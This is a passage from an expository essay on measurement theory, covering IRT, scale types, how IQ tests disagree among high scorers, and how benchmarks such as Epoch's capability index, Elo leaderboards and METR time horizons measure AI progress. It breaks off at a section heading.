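Every calculation above assumed that a single θ governs the answers to both easy and hard items. Baker's textbook lists this as a condition for ability estimates from different sets of items to agree. If the condition holds, IRT is very good for finding where a test is imprecise, but the standard error can't be used to check whether it holds. Suppose that the 20 hard items depend on practice with a certain kind of puzzle. If experienced solvers get them right and other people do not, the items' discrimination, a, will be large and the standard error at 145 will still be 4.4 points. The test would measure practice precisely, so it would be reliable but not a valid measure of intelligence. The same caution applies when researchers fit IRT to AI models instead of people.

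One way to check the condition is to test local independence, which Partchev describes as the assumption that, among people of equal ability, success on one item is unrelated to success on another. If the hard items draw on a second ability, people of equal θ who solve one of them will tend to solve the others, so these items will still be correlated after accounting for θ. But a check at an IQ of 145 requires a good number of people near that level, and a norm sample has three above it. The model may fit the sample as a whole very well, but we can learn almost nothing from this about how well it fits those three people.

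Mayer and colleagues found that the surrounding items can change which abilities a set of questions appears to measure. Their older and newer tests had 58 questions in common. A division of these questions into two abilities fitted the results very well when people answered them as part of the older test, but failed when they were part of the newer one, where a different division fitted. The researchers could not make sense of the new division and concluded that both were probably artefacts of context. They settled on a single ability, which fitted all six of their datasets after they removed eleven of the questions. These results provide little evidence about the best scorers in particular, but they suggest caution about assuming that a test still measures the same thing after someone has added a lot of harder material.

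They also raised the possibility that scores on such tests bunch at the top because there is a natural limit to how clever people can be about personality. Easy items would produce the same bunching, even among people who differ a great deal. Writing harder items is a reasonable way to tell these explanations apart. Doing so reduced the bunching somewhat, so the older items were at least part of the cause. If even very hard items had failed to spread out the scores, a natural limit would have become more plausible, but so would the possibility that the new items were bad.

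Range restriction and imprecision lower correlations among top scorers even when the nature of the ability is unchanged. If a test correlates 0.50 with an outcome in the population, the same ability with the same effect would produce a correlation of about 0.15 among the top 1 per cent. A correlation near zero would be stronger evidence of a change, provided that the study had many hundreds of people and the test had enough hard items. Even then, the test might still be measuring the same ability, and the correlation might be low because the outcome has its own ceiling or because additional ability makes less difference at that level.

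## Measurement theory and the size of score gaps

A child whose IQ rises from 100 to 115 and a child whose IQ rises from 130 to 145 have both gained 15 points. Whether they have gained equal amounts of intelligence depends on what kind of scale IQ is.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, since the third-place runner may finish one second or one minute after the runner-up. On an interval scale, equal differences stand for equal amounts. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a 20-kilogram sack is twice as heavy as a 10-kilogram one.

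The three types of scale also differ in how their numbers can be changed without losing information. An ordinal scale allows any change that keeps the order. An interval scale allows only changes of the form y = mx + c with m positive, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a ratio scale allows only multiplication by a positive constant, such as converting kilograms to pounds. The claim that AI progress is speeding up requires an interval scale, and the claim that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale.

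### How IQ gets its intervals

An IQ is a rank placed on a normal curve, so a person's answers supply only the order and the curve supplies the distances. A publisher who chose a different curve would get different distances from the same ranks:

| Curve that supplies the distances | Gap from 100 to 115 | Gap from 130 to 145 | Upper gap divided by lower gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (percentiles) | 34.1 | 2.1 | 0.06 |
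| Normal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic | 1.67 | 2.85 | 1.7 |
| Exponential | 1.15 | 2.82 | 2.5 |

All four curves put people in the same order, so no result from the norm sample could support one over another. The logistic curve is symmetrical and bell-shaped like the normal curve, with somewhat fatter tails, and it makes the upper gap 70 per cent larger than the lower one. The two gaps are equal in IQ points because psychologists stipulated the normal curve. People sometimes defend that choice on the grounds that many small, independent causes add up to a bell shape, as they roughly do for height. But the causes would add up this way only on a particular scale of intelligence, and people who make this argument assume that IQ is that scale.

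The stipulation affects any claim about how much extra ability matters at the top. Suppose that patents per person rise faster between IQs of 130 and 145 than between 100 and 115. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, points out that this could mean either that intelligence brings accelerating returns, or that its returns are steady and an IQ point covers more intelligence at the top. Both interpretations predict the same number of patents. The formula for range restriction in the previous section assumed a linear relation between ability and output, which was also partly an assumption about the scale.

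### Intervals from a link function

Item response theory (IRT) takes its intervals from the pattern of answers and not from the distribution of people. Its link function is the curve that turns θ − b into a chance of success, usually the logistic function of the two-parameter model, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). If all items discriminate equally, with a = 1, then

P = σ(θ − b)

and one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, or about 2.7, on every item and from any starting point. This gives "equal steps" a definite meaning, which the normal curve does not.

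The same model has another form, however. If A = e^θ and B = e^b, then

P = A / (A + B)

Every predicted probability stays the same, but people at θ = 0, 1, 2 and 3 now have abilities A of 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1. The step from the third person to the fourth is now more than seven times the step from the first to the second. No number of answers could show that θ rather than A is the true scale.

One can stretch the ability scale in any way that preserves order, redraw each item's curve to match, and fit the data as well as before. The logistic model fixes ability, θ, apart from its zero and unit, by assuming that every item's curve is logistic in θ. Some methods, such as Mokken scaling, drop this assumption and assume only that the chance of success rises with ability. The answers then determine just the order of the test-takers.

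Joel Michell, a long-standing critic of the assumption that psychological attributes are quantities, noticed that if every item separated people perfectly, so that everyone above its difficulty solved it and everyone below failed, the answers would again give only an order. The intervals in IRT therefore depend on people being inconsistent and, oddly, would disappear as the items became perfect. Lewis suggests that an item that separates people perfectly may not be a better instrument, since a chance of success carries more information than a pass or fail. This reply works only if the inconsistency reflects ability and not distraction or other noise.

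### In defence of the intervals

The logistic assumption can be partly tested. The equal-discrimination version, the Rasch model, requires that if one person's odds of success are three times another's on the easy items, the ratio is the same on the hard ones. Most sets of rising curves would break this rule however one stretched the scale, so a test's makers cannot guarantee the property just by choosing a scale. Multitudes' *Psychometric Approach* explains that Multitudes, an assessment for children, relies on this property to report comparable scores for children who are given different items. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, checks its English test against the Rasch model and reports fit statistics within acceptable bounds.

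With enough data, researchers can also find evidence against a particular link function. Chess ratings were originally based on a normal distribution of performances, which predicted fewer upsets by much weaker players than occurred. The logistic curve has fatter tails and predicted these upsets better. Few intelligence tests have comparable data at the top of the ability range.

A good fit does not settle whether θ or e^θ is the real amount of ability. Data in physics leave a similar choice of scale open. One reader of Lewis's essay observed that someone could count the rise from 10 to 100 kelvin as equal to the rise from 100 to 1,000. Physicists prefer the ordinary kelvin scale because so many laws take a simple form on it, but nobody has laws of that kind for intelligence.

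For many purposes, knowing the order of scores is enough. A university that wants the ten best applicants does not need to know the distances between them. Conclusions from averages and regressions also usually hold when the scale is moderately distorted, because researchers mostly use them to decide which group scores higher. People can also rank some gaps without a unit of measurement. Lewis gives the example of democracy, where the gap between the United States and North Korea is plainly larger than that between Iceland and the United States.

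### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best models come close to full marks on most AI benchmarks within a few years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models over longer periods. The index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scores of two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models' results link their benchmarks.

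The index treats each benchmark as a single large item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, and they correspond to θ, b and a. Epoch estimates all the Cs, Ds and αs together from the table of scores, using only models with at least four scores between 10 and 90 per cent. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

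Suppose one model scores 88 per cent on a benchmark and another scores 27 per cent. Undoing the link function means taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.88/0.12) = 2.0 and ln(0.27/0.73) = −1.0, so the models are three units apart if α = 1. The conversion to ECI points depends on the slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives slopes of 0.08 for a benchmark called WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A three-unit gap would be about 37 ECI points on WeirdML and 14 on ARC-AGI.

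*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, also tests a different link function, a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 per cent. The straight line accounted for 86.8 per cent of the variance in scores, against 86.4 for the logistic curve, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation. They differ most near the top of a benchmark. Going from 88 to 98 per cent takes nearly as much capability as going from 50 to 88 on the logistic curve, but only about a quarter as much on the straight line. The index reduces the effect of this difference by including harder benchmarks, where the same models score in the middle of the range, and Lewis agrees that a different link function would probably not change the broad trend. The index correlates at about 0.97 with the models' rank order.

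In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Under the formula, a five-point lead multiplies the odds of success by a factor that depends on the benchmark, about 1.5 on WeirdML and 2.9 on ARC-AGI. Both benchmarks have a difficulty of 145.4, so a model at 169 should score about 87 per cent on WeirdML and a model at 174 about 91 per cent, while both models should exceed 99 per cent on ARC-AGI. On a harder benchmark where the model at 169 scores 50 per cent, the model at 174 should score 60 per cent if the benchmark has WeirdML's slope and 74 per cent if it has ARC-AGI's.

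Score gaps can also be roughly converted into calendar time. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, or about 13 points on the published scale. At that pace, a five-point gap represents four or five months of progress.

Some small gaps are too uncertain to interpret. In an earlier version of the index, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 a score of 150.0 at medium reasoning effort and 149.6 at high effort, although the model did better at high effort on both listed mathematics benchmarks. Epoch now publishes a 90 per cent interval for each model, though the two anchor models have no uncertainty by construction. Any error in the size of the unit grows with distance from the anchors, and a model at 174 is further from GPT-5 than GPT-5 is from the other anchor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

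Epoch AI also claims more broadly that the scale is linear, so that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, though it adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. The claim about impressiveness fits poorly with the paper's own estimates, which put GPT-4 about 0.6 units above GPT-3 and GPT-5 about 1.0 above GPT-4, because many people found the second jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made GPT-5 seem less impressive, or that data on the early models were too sparse. Lewis says the distances come from the modelling assumptions and were never likely to match anyone's impressions. Impressions are poor evidence about the size of a gap, but without them "linear" means little more than that equal distances on the scale correspond to equal changes in the log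 odds of benchmark success.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from chess, and AI leaderboards use them where a judge compares two models' outputs. The expected result for player A against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

This is the chance that A wins, plus half the chance of a draw. Apart from the units, it is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of the item.

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1,271 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 1,204 on a test of building interactive 3D scenes, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). If the leaderboard uses the standard Elo formula, a gap of 67 points means Fable should win about 60 per cent of comparisons with Sonnet. The 95 per cent intervals ran from 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable and from 1,176 to 1,232 for Sonnet, so the true win rate could plausibly be several percentage points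 higher or lower.

Elo points form an interval scale of winning odds, and 10^(rating/400) turns them into a ratio scale, on which twice the strength means twice the odds against any given opponent. These odds are close to what people mean by ability in chess, where being good is largely a matter of winning, but not in most other work. In Lewis's example, Alice is 10 per cent more productive than Bob. An employer who can detect differences of 1 per cent will nearly always hire Alice, but one who notices only differences of 50 per cent will choose almost at random. Alice's Elo lead therefore depends on how small a difference the employer can detect, as well as on her productivity. Likewise, a model that wins 99 per cent of comparisons may be only slightly better, if the judges can reliably detect small differences.

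### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures them in units of human working time. Its staff collect tasks, mostly in software, and record or estimate how long skilled people need for each one. A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. The equation has the form of an IRT model with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, except that METR measures the difficulty directly.

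Time has a true zero, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. But the horizon describes only the tasks in METR's collection. METR (2026) warns that the distribution of tasks behind it is not well defined, and that different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends. The tasks are all self-contained, whereas most human projects that take months involve other people. METR says there is therefore no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project.

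The human times also depend on who does the work, so a "two-hour task" takes two hours only for a particular group of workers. When METR's own engineers and the people it recruited both did maintenance tasks on METR's code, the engineers were roughly ten times as fast.

### One trend on two axes

The best models' scores on the ECI have risen roughly linearly, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. In August 2026 Lewis argued that the two graphs show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes, although people have used the ECI graph to argue that AI is improving steadily and the time horizon graph to argue that its progress is accelerating.

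The relation between the two measures supports this. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to some of the models that had both scores and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85 per cent of the variance in log horizon:

horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

If C rises by 0.55 a year, the horizon h grows each year by a factor of e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so it doubles roughly every four months. Linear growth in C therefore means exponential growth in h, just as equal steps in θ produced growing steps in e^θ. Epoch AI likewise noted that five ECI points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon when the index began.

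Lewis found the same relation in METR's data. The percentage of tasks that the best models complete looks much like the logarithm of the horizon when plotted against time, and each extra 6 percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Lewis suspects that the horizon's exponential growth comes from how people work. Studies of human response times commonly find that the time a person needs grows exponentially with the difference between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. If so, steady gains in ability would produce exponential gains in horizon for any improving worker, human or machine.

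Treating hours as units of capability has strange consequences. Lewis cites time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that upgrade added 426, more than all progress in computing up to Opus 4.5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, also in minutes, was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but on the index's original scale it was less than twice as large.

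That does not mean the gaps between scores on the index are the right size. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so someone interested in economic value may have good reason to count hours and accept the exponential. Lewis considers this defence but finds the link between horizon and economic value too loose to rely on. The index has a similar difficulty. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither of the index's top two models met Epoch's standard for an employee.

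One commenter thought Lewis was wrong to contrast the two rates of progress, because the measures express the same thing in different units. That is very close to Lewis's own claim. Another wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with the essay. Epoch's published advice partly supports this, since it calls absolute ECI values meaningless by themselves. But it also says that a change in the trend's slope indicates faster or slower progress, a claim that requires real intervals.

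### Benchmarks that follow the models

Lewis's other objection is that benchmark makers want tests that separate current models, so the set of benchmarks changes along with the models. If progress slowed but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, models would still climb from 20 to 80 per cent on one benchmark after another at a steady rate. The ECI's slopes are meant to correct for this, but the correction assumes that every benchmark has a logistic curve, differing only in position and steepness. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all share that shape.

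The dispute matters most for 2024, when progress appeared to speed up. Ho and colleagues found that the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April of that year, and METR's data suggested that the doubling time had fallen from seven months to four. Both measures may have sped up partly because they began to test what new reasoning models were best at, so their agreement may not be independent confirmation. Developers began to release these models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in the same year that a wave of new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared. Lewis calculated that benchmarks from 2024 onwards had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. METR's collection also shifts from very short software tasks to longer ones, and its trend changes slope at about that point.

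Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. It would look the same if the newer benchmarks really were sharper and the index had corrected for them properly. Ho and colleagues are also cautious about the acceleration, which fell just short of their threshold of a twofold change. On simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38 per cent of the time on average.

They checked in two ways whether the choice of benchmarks affected their results. First, they dropped benchmarks at random. The median rate of progress hardly changed, at 0.54 units a year, so the trend does not depend on a few unusual tests. But this check cannot reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share. Second, they compared benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with the rest. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the first group, equal to two or three months of progress,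 but the difference was not statistically significant.

A more direct test, which one reader proposed to Lewis, would be to score each model only on benchmarks that existed before it. Lewis guessed that the acceleration would shrink only mildly. That result would not settle the argument, because older benchmarks may share the same faults. If the acceleration disappeared, however, that would be strong evidence that the new benchmarks had produced it.

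## Studies in which the same people take several tests

If two tests measure the same ability at the high end, the same people should score high on both. The results won't match perfectly, because every score contains some error. Researchers therefore need to estimate how much disagreement to expect from error before they interpret the disagreement they find.

### How often two good tests disagree

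Suppose that two tests each have a standard deviation of 15, that their scores follow a normal curve and that they correlate at r. The average gap between a person's two scores, whichever is higher, is then

average gap = 0.80 × 15 × √(2 × (1 − r))

If both tests measure the same ability and each has a reliability of 0.90, their scores correlate at 0.90 and the average gap between a person's two scores is 5.4 points. The table gives the gap for other correlations, and the share of people above a cut-off on one test who also score above it on the other.

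| Correlation | Average gap in IQ points | Share of those above 130 who pass 130 again | Share of those above 145 who pass 145 again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.90 | 5.4 | 59% | 45% |
| 0.80 | 7.6 | 43% | 27% |
| 0.60 | 10.7 | 24% | 10% |

Even when two tests correlate at 0.90, about two in five of the children who reach 130 on the first test miss it on the second. Half of those who score above 130 are within about four points of it, and regression to the mean lowers most of the second scores. A five-point difference that has no consequences between 98 and 103 can decide whether a child gets a place in a gifted programme when it falls between 128 and 133. McBee and colleagues (2016) point out that schools assess qualities that lie on a continuous scale, such as readiness for harder work, and then have to either admit a child or not.

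The same two tests would classify 98 per cent of all children the same way, because nearly everyone scores below 130 on both. The overall rate of agreement is therefore a poor guide to how well tests agree about the most able children.

Repeated testing makes wrongful exclusion more likely if a child has to pass every time. Pierson, Kilmer and colleagues (2011), in *Use of Brief Intelligence Tests in the Identification of Giftedness*, warn that measurement error will wrongly exclude some children in some years. If a child's true score is 135 and the test's standard error is 4.5 points, the child has a 13 per cent chance of scoring below 130 on any one test, and about a one in three chance of doing so at least once in three tests.

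Most children who score in the top few percentiles in one grade lose that status within a year or two, according to *Gifted Today but not Tomorrow*, a paper on regression to the mean. The paper attributes this partly to error, but also to differences in how fast children develop and to changes in test content and the comparison group from grade to grade. Tests taken close together are therefore better evidence about what the tests measure.

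### Two IQs from one sitting

In *Limited Internal Comparability of General Intelligence Composites*, Grieder, Bünger and colleagues (2021) calculated two or three IQs for each person from a single test battery. They used the norm samples of three batteries from German-speaking countries: the Intelligence and Development Scales (IDS-2), with 1,622 people; the Stanford-Binet, with 1,829; and the Reynolds scales (RIAS), with 2,109. Each battery has a full IQ and a quick one based on only two subtests, and the IDS-2 also has an extended one. The person's mood, the examiner and the norm sample were the same for each score, and the longer scores included the subtests of the shorter ones.

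| Scores compared | Correlation | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS-2, 14 subtests and 7 | 0.95 | 3.7 | 20 |
| IDS-2, 7 subtests and 2 | 0.82 | 7.0 | 39 |
| IDS-2, 14 subtests and 2 | 0.77 | 7.9 | 37 |
| Stanford-Binet, 10 subtests and 2 | 0.76 | 8.1 | 38 |
| RIAS, 4 subtests and 2 | 0.93 | 4.4 | 20 |

The average gaps are almost exactly what the formula gives for these correlations, so the remaining question is why some of the correlations are so low. On the Stanford-Binet, the two scores had retest reliabilities of 0.94 and 0.86. Measurement error of that size would produce an average gap of about 5.4 points, and it accounts for roughly two fifths of the variance in the gaps. With other reliability figures for the same scores, error's share ranges from a fifth to two thirds.

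The remaining difference probably comes from the content of the subtests. The full Stanford-Binet covers reasoning, knowledge, quantitative and visual-spatial ability and working memory, whereas the quick score covers only the first two. The full score also predicted mathematics grades significantly better. The gaps were about 4 points where the two scores covered the same abilities in the same proportions, and 7 or 8 points where they did not. However, the scores with matching content also shared half their subtests, while the others shared far fewer. If all subtests correlated at 0.5, a two-subtest score would differ by an average of 5.0 points from a four-subtest score that contained it, and by 6.4 from a ten-subtest score. The observed gaps were 4.4 and 8.1, so content seems to explain only part of the contrast.

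The gaps grew with IQ in most of the comparisons. Much of that growth must be regression to the mean, because Grieder and colleagues sorted people by their score on the longer test. With a correlation of 0.76, the expected gap is 7.8 points for people with a full IQ of 100, 9.8 points at 130 and 12.1 points at 145, even if the tests measure the same things at every level.

Regression to the mean would widen the gaps equally at both ends of the scale, but they were slightly wider at the top. Grieder and colleagues suggest that test ceilings contribute, and perhaps also a weaker general factor among high scorers. The extra disagreement at the top looks modest, since an above-average IQ was a significant independent predictor of the size of the gaps only for the RIAS.

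A child's IQ score also depends on how many subtests are combined, even if the child does equally well on all of them. Scoring two standard deviations above average on every subtest is rarer with ten subtests than with two, so it gives a higher IQ. If the subtests correlate at 0.5, the IQ is about 140 with ten subtests and about 135 with two.

For some age groups with IQs above 115, the internal consistency of the quick Stanford-Binet score fell to 0.30, and Grieder and colleagues report 95 per cent intervals as wide as 30 points. Those intervals are probably too wide, because their widths match a calculation that uses the population's standard deviation of 15, while the standard deviation among people above 115 is only about 7. Instead of exact scores, Grieder and colleagues recommend intervals based on retest reliability, among other options. These intervals are 14 to 21 points wide and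 overlapped for at least 94 per cent of people in every comparison.

### Three tests in Spanish schools

In *Identifying Gifted Children* (2017), Fernández, García and colleagues gave three tests to 236 pupils in northern Spain, about half in third grade and half in sixth. The Factor g test uses abstract figures and no words. The TEA-1 measures verbal, numerical and reasoning skills that matter at school, and the Badyg combines six subtests of both kinds. Only three pupils had an IQ of 130 or more on two tests, and nobody did on all three. The researchers counted 31 pupils (13 per cent) who reached 130 on at least one test, but they added up the separate counts for each test. The total therefore probably includes some children twice, and the number of different children may be nearer 28.

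Fernández and colleagues call this agreement disturbingly low and compare the 13 per cent with an expected 2 per cent. But each child had three chances to pass, so up to 7 per cent could pass at least one test even with perfect norms. The norms also seem generous in places. The third-graders averaged 109 on Factor g, so about 11 of the 117 should have reached 130, and 13 did. All seven pupils who passed 130 on the TEA-1 scored exactly 135, the highest score in either grade, so the test apparently has a ceiling there.

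Factor g and the Badyg correlated at 0.61 in third grade. That correlation predicts that between two and three children would score above 130 on both tests, and two did. Across all six pairs of tests, the correlations predict about seven such agreements, but there were three. A shortfall of that size could arise by chance roughly one time in ten, so the study is weak evidence that the tests diverge more at the top than elsewhere. Different tests identified different children as gifted largely because their results differed for children at all levels of ability.

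It is harder to explain why the tests disagreed about pupils in general. Among sixth-graders, Factor g correlated at only 0.16 with the Badyg and 0.03 with the TEA-1, while the Badyg and TEA-1 correlated at 0.75 with each other. Fernández and colleagues think that reasoning and school-based ability become less closely related as children get older. That would be surprising, since earlier work had found correlations of 0.53 to 0.81 between the Factor g subscales and the TEA tests. One sixth-grader also had a Factor g IQ of 30, even though the sample excluded pupils with severe learning difficulties. A problem with how the sixth-graders took the test, or with the scoring, seems at least as likely an explanation.

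### Mathematically gifted children on two batteries

Both of these studies had few very high scorers. *An Exploratory Comparative Study of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* (Schneider and Krüger, 2026) studied 36 children aged 12 to 14 from a German mathematics programme with a demanding entrance exam. Each child took the WISC-V and the Adaptive Intelligence Diagnosticum (AID 3) in random order, usually about two weeks apart. Most AID 3 subtests adapt their difficulty to the child. Its developers advise against combining the subtests into an IQ, but supply one for institutions that insist.

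The children averaged 132.4 on the WISC-V and 128.9 on the AID 3, a difference that was not statistically significant at the threshold Schneider and Krüger had set. The two IQs correlated at 0.55. The children's WISC-V scores had a standard deviation of only 6.9, and a range this narrow lowers the correlation between tests. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.90 that measured the same ability would correlate at about 0.69 in this group. With 36 children, the 95 per cent interval around 0.55 runs from about 0.27 to 0.74, so the tests could be measuring the same ability or abilities that overlap only partly.

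Ceiling effects made the comparison even harder. The children averaged 16.6 on the WISC-V's Arithmetic subtest, where the norm is 10 and the maximum is 19. They averaged 72 on Applied Computation, the AID 3's counterpart, where the norm is 50 and the maximum is 81. Applied Computation did not correlate significantly with any other subtest in either battery, even Arithmetic, which has similar problems. This is weak evidence that the two subtests measure unrelated abilities, because children who all score near the top of both can hardly show a correlation.

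Schneider and Krüger argue that adaptive testing is better for gifted children because it spares them dozens of dull, easy items. But it did not remove the ceilings, as 5.6 per cent of results on the adaptive AID 3 were maximum scores, compared with 5.7 per cent on the WISC-V.

The choice of subtests affected the averages much more than the choice of battery. The AID 3 also has a "primary IQ", which depends mostly on verbal and social knowledge, and the same children averaged 119 on it. A school with a cut-off of 130 would reject most of them on the primary IQ and accept more than half on the WISC-V.

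The evidence that tests share a construct is much better for the whole range of ability than for the high end. Warne (2025), the chief scientist of a company that sells an intelligence test, cites studies in which the general factors of different batteries correlated at 0.95 to 1.00. Those correlations are between factors from which a statistical model has removed error and whatever is specific to each subtest. A child's IQ score still includes both, and they can determine whether a child near a cut-off scores above or below it.

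### Extended norms

Test-makers have tried several ways to measure higher levels of ability. The easiest is to extend the norms, as the publisher of the WISC-V did. For the fourth edition of the WISC, the publisher had to recalibrate the subtests to allow scores above 19, as Pierson and colleagues describe. Extended IQs go up to 210 on the WISC-V and 225 on the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet.

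Extended norms use the same items, so they are unlikely to measure a wholly new ability. But they can magnify whatever separates children near the top of a subtest, which may be a speed bonus or knowing one unusual word. If the extra points reflect ability, extended scores should correlate more strongly than ordinary scores with a hard test taken on another day. Schneider and Krüger's design would work well for checking this, since the children in their study reached the WISC-V's maximum subtest score 31 times, but detecting a modest improvement in the correlation would take hundreds of children.

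### Above-level testing

Another approach is to give children a test made for older people. In the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), an American project that began in the 1970s, bright 12-year-olds sat the SAT, a college entrance exam. Gleser (1985) discusses a group selected in two stages. Project participants were already in about the top thirtieth of their age group, and this group scored in the top 1 per cent of participants on the SAT. The group therefore represents about one child in 3,000, which is as rare as an IQ of 151.

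Above-level testing raises the ceiling with real items. It also largely avoids the shortage of people for calibrating hard questions, because a question that is very hard for 12-year-olds may be average for 17-year-olds, who take the exam in huge numbers. The test-maker therefore knows a lot about how the question works among 17-year-olds, but not among 12-year-olds.

For a 17-year-old, an algebra question on the SAT is partly a test of remembering lessons. A 12-year-old who has had no algebra lessons has to work the method out, so the same question may be a better test of reasoning at 12 than at 17. But some 12-year-olds have learned algebra from a tutor, a parent or an accelerated class, and their scores partly reflect that early schooling. Researchers cannot tell the two groups apart from the total score. They could record which topics each child has studied and check whether questions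 that depend on taught methods are unusually easy for children who have studied those methods.

Tests of other abilities would also help. The children in the group that Gleser discusses later took nine more tests of general and specialised abilities, which the researchers had made hard enough that ceiling effects were unlikely. High scores on all nine would suggest broad ability, whereas high scores in mathematics alone would fit early teaching or a narrower talent. However, the main evidence for above-level testing is what the children did as adults.

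### High-range tests

A few enthusiasts have tried to measure much higher levels of ability than these with tests that people take at home. The best known is the Mega Test, which has 48 very hard verbal, numerical and spatial problems and no time limit. Ronald Hoeflin, who wrote it, intended it to rank adults up to the level of one in a million, or an IQ of about 171. The Mega Society, a club for people at that level, charges ten dollars to score each such test.

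No norm sample reaches that level, so Hoeflin extrapolated from the scores that Mega Test takers said they had received on supervised, timed tests. These people had chosen to take a very hard test, and many had presumably done well on earlier tests, partly through luck. If their earlier scores averaged 145 on tests with a reliability of 0.90, their true average would be about 140 or 141 even if they reported their scores honestly, and norms based on the unadjusted scores would be four or five points too high.

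Grady Towers recalculated the Mega Test's norms with the Rasch model, which cannot show how rare a score is in the general population. Redvaldsen (2020), in *Do the Mega and Titan Tests Yield Accurate Results?*, used the normal curve to recalculate the norms for the Mega Test and its harder successor, the Titan Test. This method estimates how rare each score is, but it depends on assumptions about who the test-takers were and on the normal curve remaining accurate at a rarity of one in a million, where nobody can check it.

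It is also unclear what the scores measure. Someone who solves 40 problems over two months may mainly be more patient, or like puzzles more, than someone who solves 30 in a weekend. Patience is not what people usually mean by a high IQ, though it may well matter for serious intellectual work. Answers to some of the problems have leaked, and a person at home can ask a friend or an AI model for help.

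The problems are hard enough to distinguish among people with very high levels of some ability, and reasoning probably contributes a lot to their scores. To find out how much, researchers could ask high scorers to solve new problems of the same kind under supervision and record how long each person spent on each set. If the ranking stayed largely the same and time spent explained little of it, there would be a much stronger case that the original scores measure reasoning.

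## Factor analyses of people and of AI models

Two tests may disagree about a very able person because of measurement error, or because the abilities they measure have less in common at that level. Researchers study the second possibility with factor analysis, a statistical method used to estimate how few underlying dimensions, called factors, could produce the correlations among many tests. Its best-known result is the general factor, g.

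### From a correlation table to a factor

Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, report the correlations among four tests in a group of 11,171 military recruits. (SLODR stands for Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which comes up below.)

| | Analogies | Syllogisms | Memory for shapes | Verbal memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 1 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
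| Syllogisms | 0.54 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Memory for shapes | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Verbal memory | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 1 |

The simplest factor model says that each score has two parts:

score = loading × g + remainder

The scores and g all have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A test's loading is how strongly it depends on g, and the remainder is whatever is specific to that test, including error. If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. A computer can search for the four loadings whose products come closest to the six correlations in the table. These loadings are about 0.69 for analogies, 0.63 for syllogisms and 0.57 for each memory test. The square of a loading is the share of that test's variance that g accounts for, and this share averages 38 per cent across the four tests.

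A single factor does not fit these data very well. It predicts a correlation of 0.43 between analogies and syllogisms, but the observed correlation is 0.54. For the two memory tests, it predicts 0.33, but the observed correlation is 0.46. The two reasoning tests evidently share something besides g, and so do the two memory tests. Researchers usually account for this by adding smaller factors for groups of similar tests.

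Many studies use principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted total of the test scores that captures the most variance. This total also includes some variance specific to each test, so its share is higher, at 53 per cent for the same table. Percentages from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

Suppose the correlations between subtests are lower among very able people. If eleven subtests all correlate with one another at 0.56, the total score accounts for 60 per cent of the variance on each subtest. If they all correlate at 0.26, it accounts for 33 per cent. Two people with the same total would then often have quite different strengths, and a single IQ would describe both poorly. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* suggests that particular abilities such as working memory would then matter more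 for high scorers' achievement in school, and g would matter less.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

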